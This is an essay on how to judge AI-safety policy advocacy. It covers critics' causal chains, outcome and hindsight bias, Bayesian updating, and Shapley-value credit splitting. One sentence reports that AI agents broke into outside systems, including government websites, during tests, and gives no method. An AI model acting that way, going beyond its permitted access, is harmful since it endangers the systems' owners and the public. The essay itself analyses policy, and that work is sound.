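| Chip export controls | The United States cuts China off from advanced chips; China treats AI as a contest; both countries take more risks to stay ahead | China would have competed less hard without the controls |
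| Company safety policies | AI companies publish their own rules; legislators leave supervision to the companies; binding rules come later | Legislators would otherwise have acted sooner |
| EU AI Act | Advocates help to draft and pass the Act; the Act does more harm than good | The advocates' help made the Act worse or got it passed |
| Biden's executive order | One order covers both everyday harms and extreme risks; Republicans see a single Democratic programme and oppose all of it | Republicans would have accepted the measures on extreme risks if these had come separately |

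Habryka admitted that he found the effect of a little help with drafting the EU AI Act much harder to estimate than the effect of the Act itself. In Tech Policy Press that same day, Leicht had suggested a way to link safety advocates to the Act as a whole. He wrote that they had mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models, but that when the whole Act nearly failed at the last minute, they found themselves on the side of the much broader coalition behind it. If their support was decisive, they share responsibility for everything in the Act, but Leicht did not show that it was. Habryka was least sure about the executive order, which he thought had also done a lot of good.

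### Warnings that sped AI up

Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, looked further back. In Landau-Taylor (2025), *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the chain runs roughly as follows.

1. Yudkowsky and others persuade people that superintelligent AI is achievable and would be immensely powerful.
2. Some of those people have money or technical talent, and they meet at the community's events. Peter Thiel, who gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of them and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, and months later they helped to found OpenAI.
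3. The community helps to fund and staff the new companies. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, soon received $500 million from FTX, the company of an effective altruist donor, Sam Bankman-Fried.
4. AI advances faster than it would have otherwise.
5. The world has less time to prepare, so a catastrophe becomes more likely.

Names and dates support the first three steps. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also says that *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, partly motivated OpenAI's founding. The fourth step has the least evidence. Landau-Taylor shows who met whom, but not what they would have done if they had never met. An early investor in Anthropic has replied to such criticism, arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money and that venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start.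 This reply works better for Anthropic than for DeepMind, which by Landau-Taylor's account relied on the community for its early funding.

Landau-Taylor does not believe the fifth step himself. He sees no good reason to think superintelligence is near, and if it were, he would want it sooner, before American institutions decline further. He argues that a delay could push its arrival into a less competent period as easily as into a more competent one. He is judging the activists by their own aims, so a reader who accepts his history would still have to decide whether delay is desirable before calling the result harmful.

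He also expects that if activists convince the American government that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, the government will organise and fund AI research for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their awareness campaign might speed up the research they feared. Both knew the argument and found it plausible. He concedes that people who made the argument then wrongly expected a race against foreign governments, when the race that followed was between American companies.

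Landau-Taylor's criticism and Habryka's imply nearly opposite remedies. Habryka wanted the community to say more in public, whereas Landau-Taylor thinks its public statements did the damage. The *Transformer* article gives each view a little support: fear of starting a race was a reasonable motive for keeping quiet, but the silence left room for industry lobbyists and populist politicians.

### A cause that belonged to one party

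Leicht wrote *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* after the Paris summit of 2025, when governments had turned away from safety. He argues that the successes of 2023 came from reaching leaders before anyone else had briefed them. Politicians knew that they didn't understand AI, so they wanted an expert to explain it and accepted the policy advice that came with the explanation. In Washington those politicians were mostly in the Biden administration. AI safety therefore became known as a kind of Biden-era technology regulation, and Republicans distrusted it because the other side had wanted it a year earlier. But Democrats didn't campaign on it or defend it much, so Leicht expected it to suffer when they lost but not to benefit when they won.

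Funding may have strengthened the association. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. His team had looked for such projects for years and recommended them to other donors, and he thought promising projects were scarcer than money. A commenter objected that the largest funder's reluctance discouraged founders from working with the right in the first place.

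The link from this reputation to lasting opposition has the least evidence. The political science paper *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) defines backlash as people or organisations mobilising against a policy, which weakens its supporters and makes the policy less likely to last or expand. Trump's revocation of Biden's order is poor evidence of that, because a new president can revoke orders without anybody mobilising against them. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders and actions on the same day, and most had nothing to do with AI.

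Private persuasion doesn't always provoke the other party. In Britain, experts had also persuaded Sunak largely in private, yet the opposition did not turn against his AI Safety Institute. During the 2024 election campaign, Labour's Peter Kyle promised to give it a basis in law. The American result may owe more to a polarised political system, or to the choice of an executive order, which needs no votes from the other party and can be cancelled by the next president alone.

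AI companies may also have caused some of the change. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, they called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023, but their later conduct showed that the promise meant little. If they changed position because a new administration gave them the chance, they might have done so whatever safety advocates had asked for. Leicht partly accepts this, listing the general swing against Democrats and against technology regulation among the causes.

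### Why a long chain hides the sign

The critics describe strategies in which a step can backfire and do harm, whereas a step that simply fails only wastes the work. For example, government attention to AI might produce a military programme instead of safety rules.

Suppose that someone has an 80% chance of being right about the direction in which each link works, and that the errors are independent. With two links, they judge the overall sign correctly if they are right about both (64%) or wrong about both (4%), because two reversals cancel out. That makes 68%. For *n* links, each with probability *p*, the chance is

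P(sign correct) = ½ × [1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ]

This gives 61% for three links, 56% for four and 54% for five. A person who understands every link fairly well can therefore still do little better than chance at predicting the sign of the overall effect.

Side effects make matters worse. A policy might be certain to do 5 units of good directly, but also have a political effect of 20 units, with a 55% chance of being good and a 45% chance of being bad. Its expected value is 5 + 11 − 9, or 7 units. But it still has a 45% chance of doing 15 units of net harm, and measuring the direct benefit more precisely would not change that.

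At least one part of Biden's order, its reporting rule for very large training runs, could have helped or done harm. The rule would let the government watch the most powerful models, but Lebron (2023), in *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order (from my email)*, predicted within days that the order would speed AI up. Lebron expected that OpenAI's competitors could build systems up to the reporting threshold on more equal terms, that researchers would learn to get more out of less data and computing power, and that official interest would attract money. Because the order lasted less than 15 months, nobody can observe which effect would have been larger.

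Anthropic shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the community's warnings helped create the company, they also contributed to whatever it does later. In 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the main fundraising operation for pro-safety candidates, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down that month, and that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. Whether these acts outweigh years of added competition depends on how well the slowdown works.

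One reply to the critics is to favour policies with short causal chains. Transformer recommends improving governments' ability to monitor AI and preparing for crises, which make sense whatever one thinks of extreme risks. A government that cares mostly about economic growth can use the same monitoring to spot useful technology. This is a good defence of the AI safety institutes but a much weaker one of the export controls, whose value depends on how China responds.

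Even a sound policy can become associated with one party. Leicht considered the institutes the great success of the period but thought the American one was vulnerable because it was tied to more contentious policy. It has survived but has been renamed twice. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask what has happened to the institute's mission, staff and independence.

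### Verdicts of 2025 and of 2026

Judgements of this work have changed quickly. Days after the 2024 election, Transformer predicted that Trump would repeal Biden's order but reported that his advisers were split, with Musk among those very worried about AI. After Vance's speech in Paris, Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028.

The shortest-lived verdict came in the summer of 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. After Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed a deal on it with Senator Ted Cruz, *Transformer*'s editor wrote that the AI safety ecosystem "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Less than 24 hours later, Blackburn had backed out and the moratorium had failed, as the editor admitted in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

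Republican opposition had weakened by 2026. The Week's *AI* quoted a journalist who thought the Trump administration had "pulled a 180" on oversight. Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licences for AI models, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the order also built much of what a mandatory system would need. In September, two Republican senators, Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A month later, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Republican chair of a powerful House committee supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". CeSIA's co-founder counted 39 members of Congress,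 18 of them Republicans, who had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-year.

But the opposition continued. That same September, Lau and colleagues report, Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Later that month, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI executives.

In November the Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, by WilmerHale's count. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups campaigning on AI had spent $72.3 million. Of this, $27.9 million came from industry-backed opponents of regulation and $44.4 million from AI safety groups and from populists hostile to the AI companies. Two of the populist groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) notes that the main industry network lost the only competitive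 race it had entered. Hashim expected Congress to pass a strong AI law within months, although Trump would still have to sign it.

These results count against Leicht's forecast about Democrats, but they are much weaker evidence that AI safety won votes. Hashim thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, while The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But a lifelong Democrat could give that answer without having considered voting for anyone else, so the poll does not settle whether AI changed votes. The campaign groups' record also has to be compared with the results expected without them. In a year of heavy Republican losses, a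 group that mostly opposed vulnerable Republicans would have done well even if its advertising had no effect.

WilmerHale lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the AI issues that candidates raised in the campaign, but not loss of control. Leicht had warned against alliances over jobs and data centres because the movement would later share the blame for its allies' unpopular demands. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, so the winning side in 2026 closely resembled the alliance he had advised against. His warning may yet prove right. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide over AI and voters to judge its results in 2028.

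Later events have given more support to another of Leicht's arguments. In 2024 he suggested that advocates might have done well to wait until the risks were more tangible, though he found this less persuasive if AI were to become dangerous suddenly. By autumn 2026, AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. According to LaCasse, people with knowledge of the negotiations told the news outlet Semafor that a worried Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated the bipartisan bill. Recent events thus did much of the persuading that advocates had tried to do with forecasts in 2023.

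### When to close the account

Some of these verdicts come from people with a stake in the timing. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring an AI bill, interprets the midterms as support for AI guardrails in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) and wants Democrats to act before 2028. Naming the date in advance helps guard against choosing a convenient one. A forum commenter did this for Biden's order, giving a 40% chance that by late 2025 respected AI safety people from different camps would clearly call it largely unhelpful. But a date chosen honestly can still turn out to be a bad time to judge. Late 2025 fell after Trump had revoked the order and before his own order of June 2026 moved some way towards oversight.

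Waiting longer shows more of the outcome but makes its causes harder to separate. By November 2026, any effect of Biden's order on Republicans had mixed with the effects of the break-ins, the electricity bills and three more years of AI progress. Comparing what Republicans said and how they voted just before and just after the order would be a better way to learn whether it hardened their position.

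Each link in a causal chain therefore needs to be judged at its own date, soon after it should have taken effect. Habryka's claim that company safety policies delayed regulation can be tested fairly once Congress has passed binding rules, because the record of the negotiations may show whether legislators had been waiting on the companies. Landau-Taylor's last step, from faster AI to catastrophe, has no such date because it stays unsettled for as long as the danger lasts. Funders choosing next year's grants can only use a provisional answer.

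## The case for judging the decision and not the outcome

A funder who has to choose next year's grants before the results are in can judge past decisions by what was known when they were made. Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, consider it basic that a good decision can end badly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes one of them, Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision is "a bet".

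Suppose a campaign costs 1 unit and would be worth 10 units if it succeeded. With a 20% chance of success, its expected value is 2 units, twice the cost, so it is a good bet even though it will probably fail. With a 5% chance, its expected value is half a unit, so it is a bad bet. Anyone who looks only at results will condemn most of the good bets and praise a few of the bad ones.

Judging the decision is still a demanding standard. People who worked with the Biden administration in 2021 can't be blamed for the result of the 2024 election, but they can be blamed if they never considered that the other party might win, even if the Democrats had won. Baron and Hershey point out that, for decisions in general, a complaint that somebody should have looked for more options or more information is just as true after a good result, but a bad result makes people notice it.

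### Experiments on outcome bias

*Outcome bias* means rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the decider had the same information either way. To isolate it, Baron and Hershey told participants everything relevant that the decider had known, so the outcome would add no relevant information. They ran five experiments, mostly with students at the University of Pennsylvania.

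In the first, 20 students graded 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a man of 55 whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.7 points higher when the outcome was a success.

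The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had still given higher grades to decisions that succeeded. Four of the eight wrongly believed that they had ignored the outcomes.

Medical decisions are complicated, and the students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. The third experiment therefore asked 40 people to judge choices about money, with a fair roulette wheel to settle the result. One man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice to gamble 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their judgments also depended on results that never happened. If he took the $200, they thought better of him when they learned that the gamble would have lost.

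The fourth experiment is closer to a funder's problem, because its 29 participants also predicted each physician's future competence. They knew that other staff performed the surgery, so a death could not reflect the physician's surgical skill. Baron and Hershey dropped the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count, and the remaining participants still predicted greater competence for physicians whose patients had done well.

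The last experiment tested whether people would trust a lucky decision-maker over one who reasoned well. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for them both, with a red card paying each of them $20. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck whose mix of colors was unknown, then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of reds, but not after a red one. The classmate who switched after losing had therefore made a better decision than the one who switched after winning. Yet 13 of the 29 students whose classmate had won became more willing to let the classmate choose again, compared with 3 of the 29 whose classmate had lost.

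Because the first experiment was so small, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated its heart-surgery case online with 692 participants (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each participant saw only one ending, as people usually do in life. When the physician had made the decision, the average grade was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had decided, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. These effects may be larger than in the first experiment partly because the design changed, since many of the original students remembered their earlier grades and repeated them.

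Even participants who said outcomes should not count gave higher grades after a success (d = 0.64), but only 44 people said so, and the plausible range for the effect is 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, and the average answer to that question was above 4 on a scale of 5. The replication is therefore strong evidence that outcomes change people's grades, but weaker evidence that people break a rule they accept. Aiyer and colleagues also used a single scenario and had no group that never learned the outcome, so their data cannot separate credit for good luck from blame for bad luck.

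People may count outcomes for reasons unrelated to how well the decision-maker reasoned. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish people more for worse consequences, because a court seldom knows what a defendant knew and because a simple rule sets a clear precedent. A donor could likewise pay only for results as an incentive, while admitting that some unpaid grantees had reasoned well.

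### What anyone could have known at the time

In these experiments, the experimenters told participants the odds, but someone evaluating a governance decision has to estimate how likely success looked at the time. That estimate is open to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe after an event that it was more predictable than it was.

Baruch Fischhoff published his experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Israeli students read short accounts of little-known events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible endings. Students who weren't told how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had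 ended in stalemate, and each group rated the ending it was told as likelier than the uninformed students did. Over 24 such comparisons, learning an outcome raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points on average.

When Fischhoff asked a new group to answer as if they did not know the ending, the gap was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked people to guess the answers of students who had not been told the ending. A reviewer does something similar when asking what a funder should have foreseen. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses, and they believed they would have seen its importance without being told the ending.

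Attempts to repeat this study have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists three in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. One, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants and found a clear effect, with an average d of 0.60. The catalogue records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so the failures cast more doubt on the reliability of this study's materials than on the bias itself.

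Hindsight bias and outcome bias can distort the same verdict in different ways. Someone reviewing the AI safety community's work with the Biden administration knows that Trump won in 2024 and revoked the executive order on his first day. Hindsight bias would lead this reviewer to overstate how likely that was in 2021. Outcome bias would lead them to judge the work even more harshly because of the result, even if a record from 2021 established the exact odds.

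Hindsight bias also makes it harder to learn. Fischhoff argues that people test their rules for understanding the world against past events, and that the test is weak if they forget how surprising the events were. A funder who thinks a defeat was obvious all along will blame whoever missed it instead of asking whether anyone's forecasting method could have predicted it.

### Narrow wins and narrow losses

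Professional basketball coaches have much more reason to be careful than laboratory participants, because they can lose their jobs. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined how NBA coaches changed their strategy after close games, which could have gone either way. The study covered more than 20,000 games, and coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to Price's description in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*.

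A one-point loss is almost no guide to how good a team is. Teams that had just lost by one point won about as many of the five games before and after as teams that had just won by one. Coaches even reacted slightly to their opponents' luck with free throws, which should not have affected their decisions because no defender may block these shots. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game.

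The economists estimate that overreacting makes each team lose about one extra game a season, according to BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*. *Replication* (2023) found the same pattern in the NBA, women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although it had weakened over time in some cases.

Some results in AI policy have also been close. A funder who gave up on legislation after the veto of California's SB 1047, or doubled the budget for it after the EU's AI Act narrowly survived, would be making the coaches' mistake. The comparison is imperfect because policy has no points margin to show how close a result was, and because a veto can reveal something lasting about what a governor will accept. But the moratorium fight of 2025 fits it closely, since one senator's change of mind reversed the result within a day, without much improvement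 in anyone's strategy.

### When the outcome is evidence about the decision

Lefgren and colleagues treat outcome bias as a distorted form of Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. If people can learn too much from a result, there must also be a right amount to learn, which is sometimes more than zero.

Baron and Hershey accepted from the start that an outcome can be evidence about the quality of a decision. They distinguish what only the decider knew, what only the later judge knows, and what both know. In their experiments the decider had no private information, so the outcome was irrelevant. Outside the laboratory, deciders usually know things that the judge does not, and the outcome is then evidence of what they knew and how well they used it. This evidence matters most when deciders have a motive to mislead the judge about their information.

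*Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) asks in its subtitle when such judgement is justified. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. An experiment cannot show a bias if it doesn't specify what the decider knew, because a participant who marks down a failure may be making a sensible guess about the missing information.

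This is the best reply to a strict ex ante standard, and it applies strongly to AI governance. Outsiders do not have CeSIA's private memos or a funder's internal notes, so if they are told to ignore results and grade the reasoning, they have to grade something they cannot see.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the clue. Take the campaign described earlier, where a good bet succeeds 20% of the time and a bad one 5%, and suppose that an outsider begins by thinking it equally likely that the bet was good or bad. Then

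P(good | failure) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

P(good | success) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.80

One failure lowers the chance that the bet was good only from 50% to 46%, because nearly all bets of this kind fail, whether they are good or bad. One success raises it from 50% to 80%.

Lipshitz objected that Hershey and Baron's argument was a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Applied to decisions, the fallacy would be to reason that bad decisions usually end badly, this one ended badly, and so it was probably a bad decision. That inference can mislead. On these numbers, a bad bet fails 95% of the time, but a bet that has failed has only a 54% chance of having been bad. Failure is still evidence of a bad bet, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often good bets fail too.

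In some fields, failure is much stronger evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey give the example of space shuttle accidents, after which people reasonably suspect one. Suppose that a well-judged launch succeeds 98% of the time and a careless one 80%. Starting again from even odds, one disaster cuts the chance that the launch was well judged to 9%, while one success raises it only to 55%. Much of the intuition that failure reveals incompetence comes from activities like this, where competent people nearly always succeed. They succeed less reliably when they try to change a government's AI policy.

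How much an outcome should count also depends on what else the judge has seen. Someone who has followed the reasoning in the memos and is 95% sure that the bet was good should still be 94% sure after it fails. If the judge knew all of the decider's information and reasoning, the outcome would not count at all, as the strict standard requires. The two sides therefore disagree less about principle than about how much of the reasoning a judge can usually see.

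### A policy that might have come anyway

So far the calculation assumes that an outsider can tell whether the bet succeeded. Usually the outsider sees only whether the policy arrived, and governments might have adopted it for other reasons. Suppose there was a 30% chance of that, whatever the quality of the bet. The policy fails to arrive only if both the bet and the other causes fail, so

P(policy | good bet) = 1 − 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.44

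P(policy | bad bet) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.335

With even prior odds, seeing the policy raises the chance that the bet was good to 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.335), or 57%. With no background chance, the figure would have been 80%. The table repeats the calculation for other background chances.

| Chance the policy would have come for other reasons | Chance of the policy after a good bet | Chance of the policy after a bad bet | Chance the bet was good, if the policy came | Chance the bet was good, if it did not |
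|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| 10% | 28% | 14.5% | 66% | 46% |
| 30% | 44% | 33.5% | 57% | 46% |
| 60% | 68% | 62% | 52% | 46% |
| 90% | 92% | 90.5% | 50% | 46% |

People usually give a group less credit for a policy when it is unclear whether the group caused it. The policy is then also weaker evidence about the group's judgement. If Barnett was right that governments would have regulated AI anyway, the existence of an AI law is almost no evidence of whether the people who campaigned for one had chosen well.

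The last column does not change, because other causes are equally likely to be absent after a good bet and after a bad one. When other causes might explain a success, the success is weaker evidence that the bet was good, while a failure is the same slight evidence as before that the bet was bad.

Finding out what caused the policy recovers some of the lost information. In the 30% case, once the policy has arrived, there is about a one-in-three chance that the bet worked. An investigator who established that the bet worked could return to 80%, but one who established that it played no part in the policy should go to 46%, as after an ordinary failure, even though the group got the policy it wanted.

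The calculation also assumes that good and bad bets are placed on policies with the same background chance of being adopted. A group that wants an impressive record can choose policies that are likely to be adopted anyway. Suppose that bad bets go to policies with a 60% background chance, and good bets to neglected policies with a 10% chance. The desired policy is then adopted after 62% of the bad bets and only 28% of the good ones. Seeing it adopted should lower the outsider's confidence that the bet was good from 50% to 31%. A funder who rewarded groups whenever their policy was adopted would, under these conditions, reward bad bets more often than good ones.

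### The excuse that fits every failure

If a failure is such weak evidence of a bad decision, almost no single result can refute the defence that "it was a good bet". A group could use that defence after every failure for a decade. Because AI governance has so few large bets, failures add up slowly, and defenders need to explain away only one at a time.

The defence can be sincere and still wrong. In early 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their answers. When people believed an event had not happened, they remembered giving it a lower probability than they really had. Campaigners who expected to win may likewise remember, after losing, that they thought it was a long shot. Only a forecast written down beforehand would show whether they did.

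If a group changes its stated odds after a failure, its funder can lose even the little that the failure would have taught. Suppose the group says that its campaign has a 50% chance of success, while a bad bet would have 5%, and the funder is 50% confident that the campaign is a good bet. Failure should lower that confidence to 34%. If the group later says that the chance was only ever 6%, failure is almost as likely for a good bet as for a bad one, and the funder's confidence barely moves.

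But at a 6% chance of success, a campaign that costs 1 unit and would be worth 10 has an expected value of 0.6, so by its own revised odds the group made a bad bet. To keep calling the bet good, the group also has to claim that success would have been worth more. This is easy to do in AI safety, because the outcome people hope to prevent may be human extinction, and a large enough disaster makes almost any chance of preventing it look worth the money. But the same argument would justify every rival campaign aimed at the same disaster, so a defender still has to show that the money had a better chance of helping there than elsewhere, using only what people knew when they spent it.

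## Dividing credit among several causes

A funder comparing campaigns also has to work out what each one added to a shared outcome. The obvious measure is *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action, but it can produce strange results when several actors are involved.

Suppose two advocacy groups brief the same minister about the same clause, and either briefing would have persuaded her. If one group had been absent, the clause would still have become law, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the clause would have failed if both had been absent. This is *overdetermination*, where several causes were present and each would have been enough alone. Now suppose the minister needed a legal draft from one group and public support organised by the other. The clause would have failed if either group had been absent,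 so each can claim full credit, and their credits add up to 200%.

Joey Savoie of Charity Science, an organisation that helped to start new charities, warned effective altruists that their groups were counting the same impact several times. He imagined a donor who comes across four organisations in the movement and then gives $1,000. If each organisation spent $500 on persuading such donors, each can report raising two dollars for every dollar spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. He compared this to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate teams estimated the deaths from different diseases. In one poor country, their estimates for the four biggest causes of death added up to more than the total number of deaths.

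One reader replied that the individual claims could all be correct, but that it is a mistake to add them. Each compares the real world with one in which a different group is missing, and such differences need not add up to the total. Another reader, from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, thought the problem was small in practice because few helpers are irreplaceable. The organisation rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact when somebody changed career, and it usually assumed that it had brought the change forward by six months to four years. The problem may be larger in policy, because a bill can need a sponsor, a committee, a majority and a signature, and it fails if any of them is missing.

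### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group achieves together. Line up the actors in some order, let them join one at a time, and credit each with whatever value their arrival adds. Then do the same for every other order and take the average. For *n* actors, where *v(S)* is the value that a subset *S* of them would produce alone, actor *i* receives

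φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the people in *S*. The first is the share of orders in which exactly those people joined before *i*.

A policy might need an official's signature and a convincing case that either of two groups, A or B, could make. The official, A and B can contribute in six possible orders.

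| Order of joining | Who completes the policy |
|---|---|
| Official, A, B | A |
| Official, B, A | B |
| A, official, B | Official |
| B, official, A | Official |
| A, B, official | Official |
| B, A, official | Official |

The official completes the policy in four orders out of six and gets 2/3 of the credit, while each group gets 1/6. The official's counterfactual impact is 1, and each group's is 0. As more groups become able to make the same case, the official's share grows, because she completes the policy unless she comes first. With nine such groups, she gets 90% and each group gets about 1%.

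In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) gets the same shares for an employer with one vacancy and two qualified applicants, and argues that effective altruists should use this rule instead of simple counterfactuals. The shares always add up to the total. Equal contributors get equal shares, so Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus, each get half the credit instead of none. Nobody gains by waiting to join last, and someone who would add nothing to any combination of contributors gets nothing. Only one formula has all these properties and also meets a technical condition about adding up separate projects.

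The rule also divides blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release a harmful AI model, where the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say the damage would have happened anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of it. The defence that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without effective altruists has the same form. Even if the early investors made no difference, they would still share responsibility for any harm under Sempere's rule.

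His practical argument is that Shapley values can help donors coordinate. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs both gifts and is worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each wants the largest counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project, because each can claim all 15 units, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. If they go by Shapley values, each compares 7.5 units of credit for the joint project with 10 for a separate one, so they fund the separate projects.

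A weakness of the rule is that the shares depend on how one counts the actors. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity reminds Indian parents to use a government vaccination service. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one actor, but for only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all needed. Likewise, if groups A and B merge, the official's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the advocates' combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, though nobody has done more work.

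### What a funder needs to know

For a funder deciding what to do next, *Cooperative or competitive altruism*, a forum post that builds on Sempere's, overstates the case by calling the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate.

| Case | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | If a funder had dropped group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two groups would have been enough | A 0, B 0 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | The policy still passes |
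| Both groups were needed | A 1, B 1 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | The policy fails |
| An official was needed, plus either group | Official 1, A 0, B 0 | Official 2/3, A 1/6, B 1/6 | The policy still passes |

In the top two rows the Shapley values are identical, yet dropping a group costs nothing in one case and everything in the other.

A commenter on the EA Forum illustrated the objection with two ways to spend $5,000. The first would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to pay for it anyway, and extra money would add nothing. The second would save one life and has no other donor. A simple Shapley calculation credits each donor to the first project with half of its three lives, so that project looks better, at 1.5 lives to 1. But giving to it would save only 0.003 lives on average, because the gift matters only if the other donor drops out.

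Commitments cause the same problem for Alice and Bob. If Bob has already paid into the joint project, Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or fund her own project and produce 10. If she went by Shapley values, she would fund her own. Sempere's argument therefore works best while both can still change their plans. But then they could also compare the totals and pick the larger, as a single donor with $2,000 would.

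Counterfactual impact is what would have been missing without a given actor. The Shapley value divides responsibility for a result that people achieved together, which is useful for splitting a prize or the blame. A funder choosing next year's grants needs the marginal effect, which is what one more grant would change given what everyone else is likely to do.

A grant can greatly improve the chance of success when the funder makes it, yet have no counterfactual impact in hindsight. Suppose each of two groups has a 60% chance of persuading an official, independently of the other. Funding one gives a 60% chance of success and funding both gives 84%, so the second grant adds 24 percentage points. In 36% of cases both groups persuade her, so neither was necessary. The second group made no difference in those cases, but that does not show that funding it was a mistake.

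Asking groups to estimate their own share of the credit doesn't help much. A commenter who had assessed policy organisations for donors used to ask them how much credit they deserved, but could not tell what answers such as 40% meant. The commenter had more success asking when the policy would have changed if the organisation had done nothing. That question is also hard, but the answer is a date, which other people can dispute.

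### The last days of the moratorium

A fight in the US Senate in the summer of 2025 shows how these measures can give different results in a real case. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill, and the House had passed it. States that enforced their own AI laws would lose access to a $500 million federal fund. Seventeen governors and 37 state attorneys general wrote to the Senate's Republican leaders asking them to remove the moratorium, according to Nguyen's Verge article *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

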